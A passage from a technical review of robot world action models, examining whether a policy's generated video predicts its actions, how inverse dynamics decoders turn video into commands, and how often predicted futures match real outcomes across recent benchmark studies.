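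When a model generates video and actions jointly, it is even harder to tell whether the generated future determines the action. The action tokens usually take input from the video branch's internal activations at each layer rather than from finished frames. Those activations carry the current image and the instruction as well as the partly generated future. The commands may therefore depend heavily on the video branch but very little on the part of its activations that becomes visible frames.

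At the other extreme, some architectures prevent the generated future from affecting the action. In *Forward Dynamics Models* (2026), the future branch takes the action branch's features as input, but the action branch receives nothing from the future branch. During training, errors in the predicted future still adjust the action features, so the predicted future and the action may match closely. On the robot, generating the video is optional, and editing it can't change what the arm does.

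### Robots that succeed without a future

The Fast-WAM experiments suggest that generated futures may do little for the robot even when the action part can read them. Yuan and colleagues compared Fast-WAM, which generates no future on the robot, with two variants that do. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of about 50 tasks for two-armed robots, the success rate was 91.8 percent for Fast-WAM, 91.3 percent for the video-then-action variant and 90.6 percent for the joint variant. A fourth version, which was not trained to predict video, succeeded 83.8 percent of the time. It fell much further behind the others when folding towels on a real robot, where it succeeded only 10 percent of the time. Yuan and colleagues concluded that video prediction may help mainly by improving what the network learns in training.

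*Privileged Foresight Distillation* (2026) sets out two ways to read such results. Predicting video may simply give the network better general features that contain nothing about the particular action. Alternatively, knowledge of the future may correct the action itself, in which case a policy that sees only the present loses part of the correction. The paper favours the second reading and trains a small add-on that restores the correction from the current image alone. The resulting policy benefits from foresight but doesn't generate any future observations.

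The RoboTwin averages show that a policy can work without a generated future, but not that policies with one ignore it. Averaging also obscures large differences between tasks. In clean scenes, Fast-WAM succeeded at pressing a stapler in 90 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for the video-then-action variant and 52 percent for the joint one. But these networks were trained separately, so the generated future may not be the cause of the difference.

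In *Utility-WAM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a single network to work both with and without access to its generated future, then tested the same weights both ways. Access to the future lowered average success by 0.8 points on RoboTwin and raised it by 0.8 points on LIBERO. Success changed by at most one point on 26 of the 50 RoboTwin tasks, but fell by 54 points on pressing a stapler and by 34 on putting a can in a basket. In those two tasks, the future clearly affects the robot's actions and makes them less successful. The other tasks are harder to interpret, because the robot could take a different path and still succeed.

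Zhang and colleagues then added a correction that reduced the two large losses to 6 and 14 points. They also added a gate that determines, before each action chunk, whether generating a future is worth the time. On RoboTwin, the gate skipped the video for 75.5 percent of chunks, so an inspector would have no generated future to check for those chunks.

### Unfamiliar tasks and scenes

RoboTwin and LIBERO mostly test policies under conditions like those of training, where the current image may already be enough to determine the action. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* compares two policies under a wider range of conditions. The policies shared an architecture and a training budget and differed only in whether the action tokens could read future tokens. The researchers tested both on LIBERO-Plus, which varies lighting, camera angle, object layout and other conditions. They also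 retrained both with fewer demonstrations, and withheld whole groups of tasks. In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026) trained a video-then-action policy and a Fast-WAM policy on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings, and compared them on tasks absent from the training set.

| Test | Source | Success with a future (%) | Success without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, familiar conditions | *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* | 97.75 | 96.85 |
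| LIBERO-Plus, changed conditions | Same | 67.72 | 53.75 |
| LIBERO, 10 demonstrations per task | Same | 96.95 | 88.50 |
| Withheld tasks, seen only on video | Same | 69.90 | 5.90 |
| Unseen tasks, simulation | Kapoor and colleagues | 96.7 | 9.2 |
| Unseen tasks, real robots | Same | 80.0 | 13.3 |

The fourth row is the most revealing because it covers the withheld tasks, for which the video branch had clips to learn from but the action part had no commands. Whatever the action part used about those tasks had to come through the video branch. The policy succeeded on most attempts when the action tokens could read the future tokens, but without that access, the clips barely helped.

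In Kapoor and colleagues' real-robot trials, one task was to put three blocks in a bowl. The policy with a generated future placed all three in 85 percent of trials. The policy without one placed at least one block in 80 percent of trials but never placed all three. It also sometimes handled objects unrelated to the instruction. The size of the gap depends on the test. On LIBERO-PRO, another benchmark with altered objects and instructions, jointly trained versions of the two policies averaged 51.6 and 44.5 percent.

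So the Fast-WAM result holds under familiar conditions but not under unfamiliar ones. This makes sense if the policy has two routes to its commands. The direct route from the image is good enough when the scene resembles the training data. In less familiar scenes, the action part does better if it can draw on the video generator's much broader training.

### How finished the future needs to be

None of this shows that the robot uses the frames an inspector would see. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* also tests how much of the denoising matters. The researchers took a trained policy that normally runs its video branch for ten denoising steps and stopped the branch early, without retraining. With a single pass, the branch processed future tokens that were still pure noise. The policy still beat the version without a future by 8.2 to 89.8 points across four generalization tests on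 one LIBERO suite. The other nine passes added at most 1.8 points.

When the researchers trained versions with zeros in place of the noise, success on withheld tasks dropped from 97.2 to 9.8 percent, and learned placeholder values did about as badly. They think the network learned during video pretraining to start from noise, so noise prompts it to start working out a future. On this basis they built Simple-WAM, which stops after the first pass. It reached 79.5 percent on LIBERO-Plus, well above the policy that generates the whole video. They suggest this is because changed lighting or camera angles can spoil a generated video but not a future left as noise. *Foresight Without Seeing* (2026) describes a similar design, with a single pass over noisy slots for the future and no video.

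This result is awkward for the transparency claim because the action part needs the first stage of the computation that leads to a video, but not the video itself. Someone could run the denoising to the end and watch a sharp clip, but the commands would have come from the network's internal activity before any picture existed.

The clip may not even show the movement the robot makes. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the first step of a standard video generator, starting from pure noise, points toward the average of all the plausible futures. For the block-reaching robot, with its 70–30 split between left and right, that average is a blur of the two reaches. Later steps turn the blur into one clear reach, say from the left, while the action part, which works from the network's activity at the first step, may produce a reach from the right. This mismatch could be rarer than the example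 suggests, because the network's inner layers may hold more detail than its averaged output. But a single-pass design doesn't guarantee that the clip and the commands will match.

iWAM tries to keep the speed of a single pass without the averaging. Kapoor and colleagues train the video model to jump from any given noise sample to one specific future, and the action part reads the model's inner activity during that jump. It succeeded on 93.3 percent of the unseen simulated tasks, close to the 96.7 percent of the policy that generates a full future. In principle this design is friendlier to an inspector, because the jump that supplies the action part's features also yields an estimate of the future they relate to. On the robot, however, iWAM doesn't decode that estimate into a picture.

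During iWAM's development, the action part fitted the recorded commands much less well when it was trained on futures the model had sampled itself instead of the recorded future, even when the sampled futures were complete. A sampled future may show the gripper closing early while the recorded commands close it late. Training on many such mismatched pairs would probably lead a network to give the future less weight. For any policy whose action part reads a future, whether the robot follows its video may therefore depend on how its developers paired videos with commands, which a diagram of the architecture would not show.

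### Editing the future inside the policy

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, ran the most direct tests of whether the generated future determines the action. They first trained six designs in a common framework and compared two matched pairs. In each pair, one policy's action tokens could read the generated future and the other's could not. On LIBERO-Plus, the policies with access did better by 16.14 and 14.93 points. On RoboCasa-GR1, a simulated humanoid benchmark used to test familiar conditions, they did worse by 2.33 and 4.00 points. This fits the pattern of the other comparisons, but Tang and colleagues note that comparing separately trained policies can't establish what effect the generated future has at run time.

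They therefore edited the future latents inside two trained policies while those policies were running. One was a joint design. The other was what they call bidirectional, in which the video and action parts also exchange information in both directions. Each policy's future had two slots, an earlier and a later one, and the researchers left the slot for the current frame alone. They made two kinds of edit:

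- *Content corruption* mixed noise into each future slot at strengths of 10, 25 or 50 percent, while preserving the average and spread of the values in each channel.
- *Temporal reversal* swapped the earlier and later slots, for the last 25 or 50 percent of the denoising or for all of it.

| Strongest edit | Conditions | Change in actions | Loss of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content corruption | Familiar and unfamiliar | Under 1% | No substantial change |
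| Temporal reversal | Familiar (RoboCasa-GR1) | 2.30–2.41% | 6.08–11.08 points |
| Temporal reversal | Unfamiliar | 12.79–14.36% | 24.24–32.37 points |

Tang and colleagues conclude that generated futures influence actions mainly through their order in time, and that policies largely tolerate errors in the exact content. The reversal results do show that the futures affect actions, since swapping two slots changed the commands and, under unfamiliar conditions, lowered the policies' success rates by about 25 to 33 percentage points. The conclusion about content is harder to accept.

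A half-and-half mixture with noise still contains the original picture, so a noisy clip of an arm reaching left still shows an arm reaching left. These policies were also trained by denoising, which taught them to extract useful information from noisy futures, so they should be able to handle the mixture. Reversal changes content as well as order, because the slot for the near future now shows the scene as it should look later. The two edits may differ less in kind than in how badly each misleads the action part.

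Both edits also fail to test whether the action changes to match the edited future, because the reported figures give only the size of the change in the commands. After a reversal, an arm that followed the edited video would move towards the later position first. It could fail the task, but so could an arm that simply became erratic, so failure would not distinguish the two. Replacing one sensible future with another that calls for a different movement would settle the matter.

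Experiments on real robots suggest that the generated future's influence on the action also varies within a single task. In *Learning to Use Imagination*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a joint policy on five long tasks, such as packing objects and handing over a plate, and perturbed the near, middle and distant parts of its future separately. Changes to the middle and distant parts reduced completion most while the arm was searching for an object or approaching it, whereas changes to the near part mattered more during grasping and placing. A version of the policy that couldn't read its future had a larger share of its failures before contact, though the share alone doesn't show how many more failures there were. If this pattern holds generally, the last part of a clip may be a better guide to where the arm is heading than to how it will grip an object.

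### A gain from looking three seconds ahead

*GlanceWAM* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest evidence so far that a policy can come to rely on a complete predicted image. The paper argues that most policies look only as far ahead as the next action chunk, by which time the scene has hardly changed. Its system instead predicts, in the background, one frame about three seconds ahead and reuses it for about four chunks. The frame stays in latent form on the robot.

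On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, GlanceWAM succeeded 72.2 percent of the time, against 64.4 percent for a policy that used the same video training but no predicted frame. The success rate depended on how far ahead GlanceWAM predicted, with 66.3 percent at 1.4 seconds and 71.6 percent at 3.0 seconds. This may partly explain why Yuan and colleagues found so little benefit from generating a future, since their variants predicted only over the length of one chunk.

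The group then set the predicted frame's tokens to zero in a trained policy. Success fell from 71.5 to 61.6 percent, below the rate for the policy that had never had a predicted frame. Training had sometimes dropped these tokens at random, so their absence wasn't entirely new to the policy. The researchers also replaced small patches of the predicted frame with the matching patches of the current image. The commands changed most when the patch showed the coming interaction, such as the gripper at the edge of a cabinet door. The action part was therefore sensitive to particular content in the frame, which is evidence against a broad reading of Tang and colleagues' conclusion, though the patch test covered only 12 situations.

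As with Simple-WAM, the sharpness of the generated frame made little difference. The robot completed 71.2 percent of tasks with frames generated in one step and 71.5 percent with frames generated in ten, though the one-step frames were visibly less sharp. The action part seems to use the rough layout of the scene. With the frame blanked out, the robot still completed about six tasks in ten, so much of its behaviour must come from the current image and the instruction.

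### Agreement through a common cause

The videos and actions of a decoupled policy can agree often enough to look connected. Imagine training data in which the block lies either on the left of the table or on the right, and the demonstrators reach from the nearer side 95 percent of the time. A decoupled policy learns this habit twice, once for videos and once for commands, and makes a separate random choice for each. With the block on the left, the video and the arm match with probability

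$$0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905.$$

A policy whose arm does follow its video 95 percent of the time has a match rate of 0.95, too close to the decoupled policy's to tell them apart in a few dozen trials. If the block is in the middle, where the demonstrators went either way equally often, the decoupled policy's match rate drops to 0.5, while the other policy's stays at 0.95. Replacing the video separates the two policies even in the easy scene, with the block on the left. When the substituted video shows a reach from the right, the arm comes from the right 95 percent of the time under the policy that follows its video and 5 percent of the time under the decoupled policy.

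A generated video can be useful for predicting a robot's action even if it doesn't determine that action. A barometer doesn't cause storms, but people rely on it because they have checked it against a lot of weather. An inspector could likewise rely on the video if such videos had a good record of matching the robot's actions. But that record would cover only the kinds of scene it was collected in, and a record from familiar scenes is the easiest to collect and the least informative. The record should also include scenes where more than one action would be reasonable.

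### Tests on video-then-action policies

Tang and colleagues edited the generated futures of only their joint and bidirectional policies, not those of the two other policies they trained, one that generates video before actions and one that interleaves video and actions in time. They place LingBot-VA in the interleaved class.

*mimic-video* (2025) reports a test that comes close. Its action decoder normally reads latents from a predicted video. When the researchers replaced these with latents from the real future frames, success became nearly perfect, whether or not the video model had received further training on robot data. This edit is more informative than adding noise because it shows that the decoder can turn a better future into better actions. GlanceWAM also generates its future before its actions, so blanking its predicted frame broadly tests this design, although its action part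 also reads the current image. Yu and colleagues' local-context model succeeded without being able to read the instruction, which also suggests that the generated future guides the actions.

In these tests, however, the generated future matched the instruction. To test the harder case, where they conflict, researchers could tell a video-then-action robot to put the block in the red bowl, then replace its generated future with a clip of the block going into the blue one, leaving the camera image and instruction unchanged. UniPi's arm would have to head for the blue bowl. LingBot-VA's action part also receives the instruction, so we can't tell from its architecture alone which bowl the arm would go to.

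## Whether the actions carry out what the video shows

A policy's commands can depend entirely on its video and still produce the wrong movement. In *StableIDM*, Li, Jing and colleagues (2026) gave the same generated videos to four inverse dynamics models and ran the resulting commands on a real robot. The robot grasped the object in 11.5 percent of attempts with the worst model and 53.8 percent with the best, and a viewer could not have told from the videos which model was in use.

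### Why the frames leave the commands open

*Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* describes VERA, an MIT-led system whose inverse dynamics model shows where the ambiguity comes from. A network looks at an image and estimates how far each pixel $p$ would move for a small change in each command. These estimates form a matrix $J_p$. If $v_p$ is the motion of that pixel between two generated frames, VERA picks the command change $\delta a$ that minimises

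$$\sum_p \lVert J_p\,\delta a - v_p \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \delta a \rVert^2.$$

The first term is small when the command would reproduce the motion in the video, and the second is small when the command is small. If several commands fit the frames equally well, the smallest is chosen.

A made-up example with one pixel, one command and $\lambda = 1$ illustrates how this affects movement the camera can barely detect. If a sideways command of 1 shifts the pixel by 10, a video showing a shift of 50 decodes to a command of 4.95, close to the correct 5. If a command of 1 towards the camera shifts the pixel by only 0.1, a command of 5 appears as a shift of 0.5, which the formula decodes to about 0.05, so the arm hardly moves. VERA uses many pixels and often several cameras, which helps, but *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* reports that VERA's decoding still gets worse when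 a predicted change involves little visible motion. VERA also can't work out forces from images.

The arm may also move out of view. On recordings of household tasks, the average error of Vidar, an earlier model, more than tripled when the arm filled less than 15 percent of the image. Li and colleagues' model, StableIDM, fills in missing parts of the arm from earlier frames and uses the direction of the visible segment to help infer the rest. On the harder recordings, it got every part of the command within tolerance 30.7 percent of the time, compared with 18.6 percent for Vidar. StableIDM's average error also more than tripled, though from a lower starting point.

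*TC-IDM* (Mi, Bao and colleagues, 2026) decodes the gripper's motion rather than the whole arm's. It tracks points on the gripper in three dimensions and calculates the gripper's path from the ten tracks that best fit the motion of a rigid object. A separate small network estimates how far the gripper should open. In replay tests on a real robot, which measure the best the decoder could do, it succeeded on 93.3 percent of easy tasks but only 28.9 percent of hard ones, such as putting chopsticks into a bamboo tube. If the gripper warps in the generated video, the system discards the tracks that don't fit a rigid motion, so the robot performs a cleaned-up version of what the video shows.

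### Arms that bend and jump

A generated arm can bend in the middle of a rigid link, pass through itself or jump between frames. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards*, plotted the commands decoded from generated videos. Coherent motion gave smooth commands, while visible glitches came with erratic ones, especially for the gripper and the joint nearest to it. At the 16 commands per second the group used, even a 17-degree jump lasting a single frame implies a joint speed of about 270 degrees per second, which is more than the 225 that the fastest joints on their real robot can reach.

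Their method, EVA, retrains the video generator and leaves the inverse dynamics model frozen. The generator makes eight videos for each prompt, and the inverse dynamics model decodes each into a series of joint positions. From the differences between successive positions, EVA calculates velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The reward is

$$R = -(\lambda_j P_j + \lambda_\alpha P_\alpha + \lambda_v P_{\text{vel}} + \lambda_a P_{\text{acc}}),$$

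where $P_j$ and $P_\alpha$ penalise jerk and acceleration in general, while $P_{\text{vel}}$ and $P_{\text{acc}}$ penalise only the amounts by which the movement exceeds the robot's limits. Reinforcement learning then makes the better-scoring videos more likely.

People rated a video "perfect" if the arm, the contacts and the task all looked right. They gave that rating to 68.1 percent of the original generator's videos and 83.8 percent of EVA's. Success in simulation rose less, from 45.81 to 52.29 percent over 21 tasks. It rose by a similar amount with a second inverse dynamics model that was not used in training, so the gain was not specific to the first model.

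Wang and colleagues also tried smoothing the decoded commands without changing the videos. On three tasks, the success rate went from 53.0 to 51.7 percent, whereas EVA reached 65.0. Smoothing can hide a jump in the commands, but it can't recover the movement that the faulty frames should have shown.

The reward can miss wrong commands if they are smooth. When training went on too long, some videos earned high rewards although the arm barely moved, touched things in the wrong way or had an impossible shape. The group stopped training before this became persistent. It is more worrying for an inspector that 83.8 percent of videos looked perfect while 52.29 percent of attempts succeeded. These figures come from separate trials, and some attempts may have failed for physical reasons, but a perfect-looking video clearly did not guarantee success.

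### Convincing videos that fail when executed

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, separated faults in the video from faults in decoding commands from it. They trained an inverse dynamics model on 9,637 hours of mostly robot data, froze it, and gave it videos from different sources. On LIBERO tasks absent from the training data, replaying the original recorded commands succeeded 72.3 percent of the time, and commands decoded from real recordings succeeded 57.0 percent of the time, so decoding lowered the success rate but worked reasonably well. With videos from two generators, Cosmos and Wan 2.2, success fell to 0.4 and 0.3 percent.

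Three raters watched each of 200 Cosmos videos without knowing the outcome. By majority vote, 77.0 percent of the videos were plausible and 67.5 percent appeared to show the completed task. Only 0.5 percent of the 200 worked when executed.

The failures came mostly from details of the generated frames that the raters missed, rather than from the inverse dynamics model. A separate method, which recovered the movement by geometry, did no better with generated frames. On 300 cases chosen because the original commands worked, it succeeded 92.0 percent of the time with real frames and 3.0 percent with generated ones. Two other inverse dynamics models also failed almost every time on Wan 2.2's videos.

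These details can be as small as four pixels. In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues shifted the gripper by that much relative to the object in short recorded clips. Execution success fell from 75.5 to 23.0 percent, yet raters still found 86.0 percent of the clips plausible. A matching edit to the background left success at 72.5 percent.

These results make it harder to say that a video was good and the actions were wrong. The commands may reproduce the gripper's path in the video exactly, yet the real fingers close just beside the block. The video also shows the block rising, which no command can cause unless the fingers are in the right place. So the actions can match the arm's motion in the video without producing the result the viewer cares about.

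Decoders can also fail when the motion in the video is correct. In a test on real recordings with added camera noise, replaying the original commands succeeded 83.8 percent of the time, but none of the three inverse dynamics models had a success rate above 3.6 percent. A person could probably still have followed the arm's motion in many of those clips.

To fix this, the group retrained the generators using the frozen inverse dynamics model. The model decodes each generated frame into a command, and the generator is penalised when that command differs from the recorded one or from the one the model decodes from the real frame. This raised success on the unseen LIBERO tasks to 47.0 percent for Wan 2.2 and 51.7 percent for Cosmos. Because the inverse dynamics model stayed the same, the improvement came from better videos.

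Fewer attempts failed after the retraining, but the failures were no easier to spot in the videos. Among the Cosmos attempts that failed, 67.3 percent of the videos appeared to show success before the retraining, and 65.6 percent did afterwards. Such misleading videos also affect tests of decoders. *PoseDiff* (2025) tests its decoder only on generated videos that plausibly show the task being done, to keep the video generator's mistakes out of the score. If a video with a four-pixel error can pass as plausible, some of those mistakes will still count against the decoder.

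Automatic image comparison doesn't solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues tested how well various scores separated the frames that led to success from those that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A standard measure of image similarity scored 0.55, while a comparison of the positions of the gripper and object scored 0.82. Both require a recording of the correct future, which an inspector doesn't have before the robot moves.

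### A planner that never learns commands

VERA's video planner trains on footage of robots but never on their commands, and only its inverse dynamics model, the decoder, learns to act. Engineers can therefore replace the decoder and keep the planner. With the same planner, a replica of UniPi's decoder, which computes commands directly from pairs of frames, succeeded 0 percent of the time on a simulated robot arm, while VERA's own decoder succeeded 94.0 percent of the time. On a simpler task, pushing a T-shaped block, the replica succeeded 74.4 percent of the time and VERA's decoder 92.5 percent.

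On basic tasks with a real arm, such as picking up a named object, VERA succeeded 60 percent of the time and DreamZero 90 percent. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* reports that when VERA failed, the generated video consistently showed the task being completed, and the failure usually came from decoding the video into actions. The videos still showed which object the robot was going for. In a harder test, where the robot had to press a button hidden behind a wall, DreamZero's video didn't contain a working plan, so a viewer could have predicted the failure.

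VERA also executes only the start of each video. In its standard setting, it generates four latent frames, decodes the first into commands and then generates a new video, so the other three frames never become commands, however good the decoder is.

### One video, many readings

1X's system for its NEO humanoid also decodes a finished video, but it estimates the movement many times from the same video. Its inverse dynamics model takes two frames that are eight frames apart and generates a stretch of movement by denoising random noise. Different noise can give different commands for the same two frames, and several estimates cover the same moment because the eight-frame windows overlap. 1X averages all the estimates for each moment, which makes the movement smoother, and NEO executes the average.

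This appears to be an average over readings of one video, since almost all of 1X's reported results use a single generated video per attempt. In the exception, 1X generated several videos and executed the best one. NEO's movement therefore derives from one video, but it may not match any single reading of that video. If half the readings have the gripper closing at 2.0 seconds and the other half at 2.4, the averaged command holds it half-closed for 0.4 seconds, which no reading contains and the video may not show. Averaging over different videos would be much worse, since it could blend a reach from the left with one from the right.

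1X shows generated and real clips side by side and says they generally align well, but it gives no measure of how closely they match. It attributes some of NEO's undershooting and overshooting to poor depth estimation caused by training on single-camera video. A small error in the picture can mean a large error in how far the robot moves toward or away from the camera.

When 1X looked at eight generated videos and picked the best for the tissue-pulling task, success rose from 30 to 45 percent, though more than half of the chosen videos still led to failed attempts. To choose between versions of its video model, 1X also decodes their videos into commands and compares these with the commands from a real recording.

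### Rendering the commands

An inspector could test the decoding by turning the commands back into pictures and comparing them with the original video. VERA contains a simple version of this test. Its matrix $J_p$ predicts the pixel motion that a command would cause, so the difference $J_p\,\delta a - v_p$ is the motion in the video that the chosen command fails to reproduce. If the generated arm stretches in a way the real arm can't, this difference should be large. But if two commands would look the same, the difference will be small even if VERA has picked the wrong one.

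A full learned video model could render whole clips, but it may show what usually happens instead of what the commands would do. *Diffusion ReRoll* (2026) tested this by setting all the commands to zero, which should have kept the arm still. An inverse dynamics model then estimated how far the arm moved in the generated video. Even with the best of three video models, the estimate was 0.30 metres, compared with 0.35 metres in successful demonstrations. Some of that movement may be the estimator's error. *Cycle WAM* (2026) trains a model so that converting between actions and video gives consistent results in both directions. Its rendered frames are more accurate than those of an earlier model, but the comparison doesn't measure whether they respond properly when the commands change.

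A geometric model of the robot is safer for this purpose. It calculates the position of every link from the joint angles, so it has no learned bias toward showing successful grasps. But it can't show how objects will respond.

| What goes wrong | What a viewer of the video would wrongly believe | Would rendering the commands expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder chooses too weak a grip | The robot will hold the object firmly | No, both grips look the same |
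| Decoder misses movement towards the camera | The gripper will reach the object | Yes from the side, barely from the original view |
| Decoder guesses the hidden part of the arm wrongly | The whole arm will move as its visible part suggests | Yes, if the rendering includes the whole arm |
| Generated arm bends or jumps | The real arm will move smoothly past the glitch | Yes, as jerks or excessive speeds |
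| Generator draws the gripper slightly off the object | The grasp will work | Only if the rendering is very precise |
| Decoder misreads a sound video | The robot will make the movement shown | Usually, if the error is visible |
| Averaging blurs the timing of the grip | The gripper will close at the moment shown | Yes, if the rendering includes the gripper |

To detect the misplaced gripper, the inspector would have to draw the arm in its commanded pose over the real camera image, because the generated frames may also show the object in the wrong place. The inspector would also need to know the camera's position accurately enough to detect an error of about four pixels.

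## Whether events match the generated future

The rest of the scene may differ from the generated video even when the robot's arm follows it exactly. Researchers measure how often this happens by having a policy generate a future and an action chunk, running the commands, and comparing the predicted image with what the camera records. The match is often good in familiar scenes, even when the robot fails at its task, and much worse in unfamiliar ones.

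### Scoring the match

Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, call the closeness of this match *action-state consistency*. For a predicted observation $\hat{o}$ and the real one $o$, the score is

$$c = \exp\left(-\alpha\, d(o, \hat{o})\right),$$

where $d$ is the mean squared difference between the two images' latents and $\alpha$ is 0.1. A perfect prediction scores 1. A distance of 0.5 would give a score of 0.95, and a distance of 2 would give 0.82. Changing $\alpha$ stretches the scale without reordering the predictions, so the score is good for ranking them, but a score of 0.82 means little on its own.

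Ruan and colleagues scored Cosmos Policy on 24 simulated kitchen tasks and LingBot-VA on RoboTwin, and standardised the scores within each task because some tasks are easier to predict than others. Successful episodes scored higher than failed ones on average, by 0.76 standard deviations for Cosmos Policy and 0.99 for LingBot-VA. A simple classifier using only this score separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.77 for Cosmos Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

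These AUCs overstate how well the score separates successes from failures, because they exclude the tasks in which failures were more consistent than successes. The gaps of 0.76 and 0.99 include those tasks, and would correspond to AUCs of about 0.70 and 0.76 if the scores followed bell curves of equal width. An inspector who did not know in advance which tasks to exclude would probably get AUCs closer to these lower values.

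In the tasks they left out, such as turning on a sink faucet, the robot often stalls when it fails. Neither the predicted scene nor the real one changes much, so the prediction comes true and the robot can score well by doing very little. Ruan and colleagues call this *background collapse*. More generally, consistency tended to be lower when the scene changed more, with correlations of −0.47 for Cosmos Policy and −0.35 for LingBot-VA.

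A high AUC also doesn't establish that the generated videos predict failure. If a generator showed success every time, its videos would match events when the robot succeeded and not when it failed. Consistency between videos and events would then separate successes from failures almost perfectly, even though no video had predicted a failure.

The score also can't be calculated until the robot has acted. In a simulator, researchers can get around this by resetting the scene. Ruan and colleagues ran eight candidate chunks from the same state and kept the one whose outcome best matched its prediction, which raised Cosmos Policy's success rate from 66.6 to 68.0 percent. The gain was small even with resets, and a real robot that spills a glass of water can't undo the spill to try the next candidate. Ruan and colleagues also tested a substitute that compares the predicted futures with one another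 before the robot moves.

### What one policy predicted before it failed

Checking whether generated futures warn of failure requires looking at the predictions that came before failures. Sidorov and colleagues did this for GreenWAM, which generates video and actions jointly. They tested it on all 50 RoboTwin tasks, in clean scenes like those in its training demonstrations and in randomised scenes with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights. The policy runs 16 commands, about a second of movement, before generating a new chunk. After each chunk, the researchers compared the predicted head-camera frames with those the simulator rendered.

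Their measures included LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look, and PSNR, which measures pixel error on a logarithmic scale. They compared the predictions' PSNR with that of a baseline that repeats the last real frame. This baseline is a sensible guard against background collapse because it is hard to beat when nothing moves. In successful clean episodes, GreenWAM's predictions beat it by a median of 9.6 decibels, which corresponds to roughly a ninth of the baseline's squared error.

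In clean scenes, an episode's average LPIPS error was only weakly related to whether it succeeded. The success rate stayed between 86 and 96 percent for all but the 6 percent of episodes with the largest errors. In randomised scenes, the success rate fell from 85 percent in the group with the smallest errors to 27 percent in the group with the largest, which contained a third of the episodes.

Some of this link could arise because a failing robot ends up in odd situations that are hard to predict. But the link already appeared in the first 100 steps, when most of the task remained. Randomised episodes with accurate early predictions succeeded twice as often as those with poor ones. This doesn't show that bad predictions cause bad actions, since a strange background could make both worse.

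A separate experiment somewhat supports the causal reading. Sidorov and colleagues trained two versions of the policy from the same starting point, using a tenth of one version's training examples for pure video prediction. That version succeeded 8.0 percentage points more often in randomised scenes and about equally often in clean ones. Extra training on prediction therefore helped where predictions tended to be poor, but the experiment didn't measure whether the predictions themselves improved.

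They then reviewed 20 randomly chosen failures from each setting. In 19 of the 20 failures from the clean setting, the policy had correctly predicted the scene that followed, including the bad outcome, such as the gripper never releasing a block or an object landing beside its target. With such a small sample, the true share could be as low as about 75 percent. The result still supports the transparency claim, because a viewer who knew the task could have seen many of these mistakes in the predicted video.

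The warning would have been short, though, because each prediction covers only about a second and starts from a fresh camera image. Once a block is in the wrong place, the next video starts with the block there, and the rest of the scene is fairly easy to predict. The review doesn't show that the policy predicted the mistake several seconds before making it.

In randomised scenes, Sidorov and colleagues traced 13 of the 20 failures to how the policy perceived the changed scene. These 13 include two kinds of failure, which they did not count separately. In some cases the predicted scene differed from what happened, so the video would have misled an inspector. In others the robot grasped a distractor, an object unrelated to the task, and the video correctly showed it doing so, which would have given an inspector useful warning.

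The comparison may also miss some errors. Raising or lowering the table by up to 3 centimetres cut success by 8 points, but the researchers compared frames from the head camera, where the change is barely visible. A prediction could look right in those frames while the gripper was at the wrong height.

Ye and colleagues, who developed DreamZero, attribute most of its failures to video generation rather than action prediction, whereas GreenWAM's clean failures had accurate videos and badly chosen actions. Sidorov and colleagues suggest that both accounts are right, with DreamZero's applying to unfamiliar conditions and theirs to familiar ones. The accounts differ less for someone watching the video, because if DreamZero generates a bad plan and the arm carries it out, events still match the video. A viewer could then foresee the failure, as when DreamZero's video never showed a workable way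 to press the hidden button.

### Bias toward imagined success

GreenWAM's predictions included its own failures, but many video generators may leave failures out because robot training data consists mostly of successful demonstrations. Developers tend to discard the rest. A generator trained on such data can learn that a gripper near a cup usually goes on to lift it, and show the cup being lifted regardless of the robot's commands.

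Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call this *optimism bias*. They define it as the probability that a generated video shows success when the commands would really lead to failure. If $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $\hat{v}$ is the generated video and $v^{*}$ is what would really happen, then

$$\text{optimism bias} = P\left(Y(\hat{v}) = 1 \mid Y(v^{*}) = 0\right).$$

To measure it, they take a successful command sequence and add a mistake, such as loosening the grip, releasing the object early or overshooting the approach. For models that take text instead of motor commands, they describe the same mistake in words. A vision-language model then judges whether the generated video still shows the task succeeding. The table gives results for 7 of the 12 model configurations they tested.

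| World model | Ordinary tasks completed in the video (%) | Failures shown as failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| Same, further trained on GR-1 humanoid data | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| Same, further trained on GR-1 humanoid data | 92.0 | 12.8 |
| Wan 2.1 | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| Happy Horse | 96.0 | 56.4 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100.0 | 35.9 |

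Further training on successful robot data made the smaller DreamDojo model much better at showing ordinary tasks and worse at showing failures. The larger models were no better at showing failures than the smaller ones. Wan 2.1 scored best on failures, but it also failed to show completion in 42 percent of ordinary tasks, so it may have gotten some failures right only because it often doesn't show tasks being completed. The percentages appear to be based on about 40 test cases, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

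Yang and colleagues assume that their spoiled commands would fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked whether similar commands fail by running them, spoiled to different degrees, in a simulator and on a real arm. On one suite of LIBERO tasks, 1,196 of the 1,680 spoiled sequences in their test set still succeeded. MiraBench's changes to the commands may be more severe, but some of the predictions it counts as optimistic could be correct.

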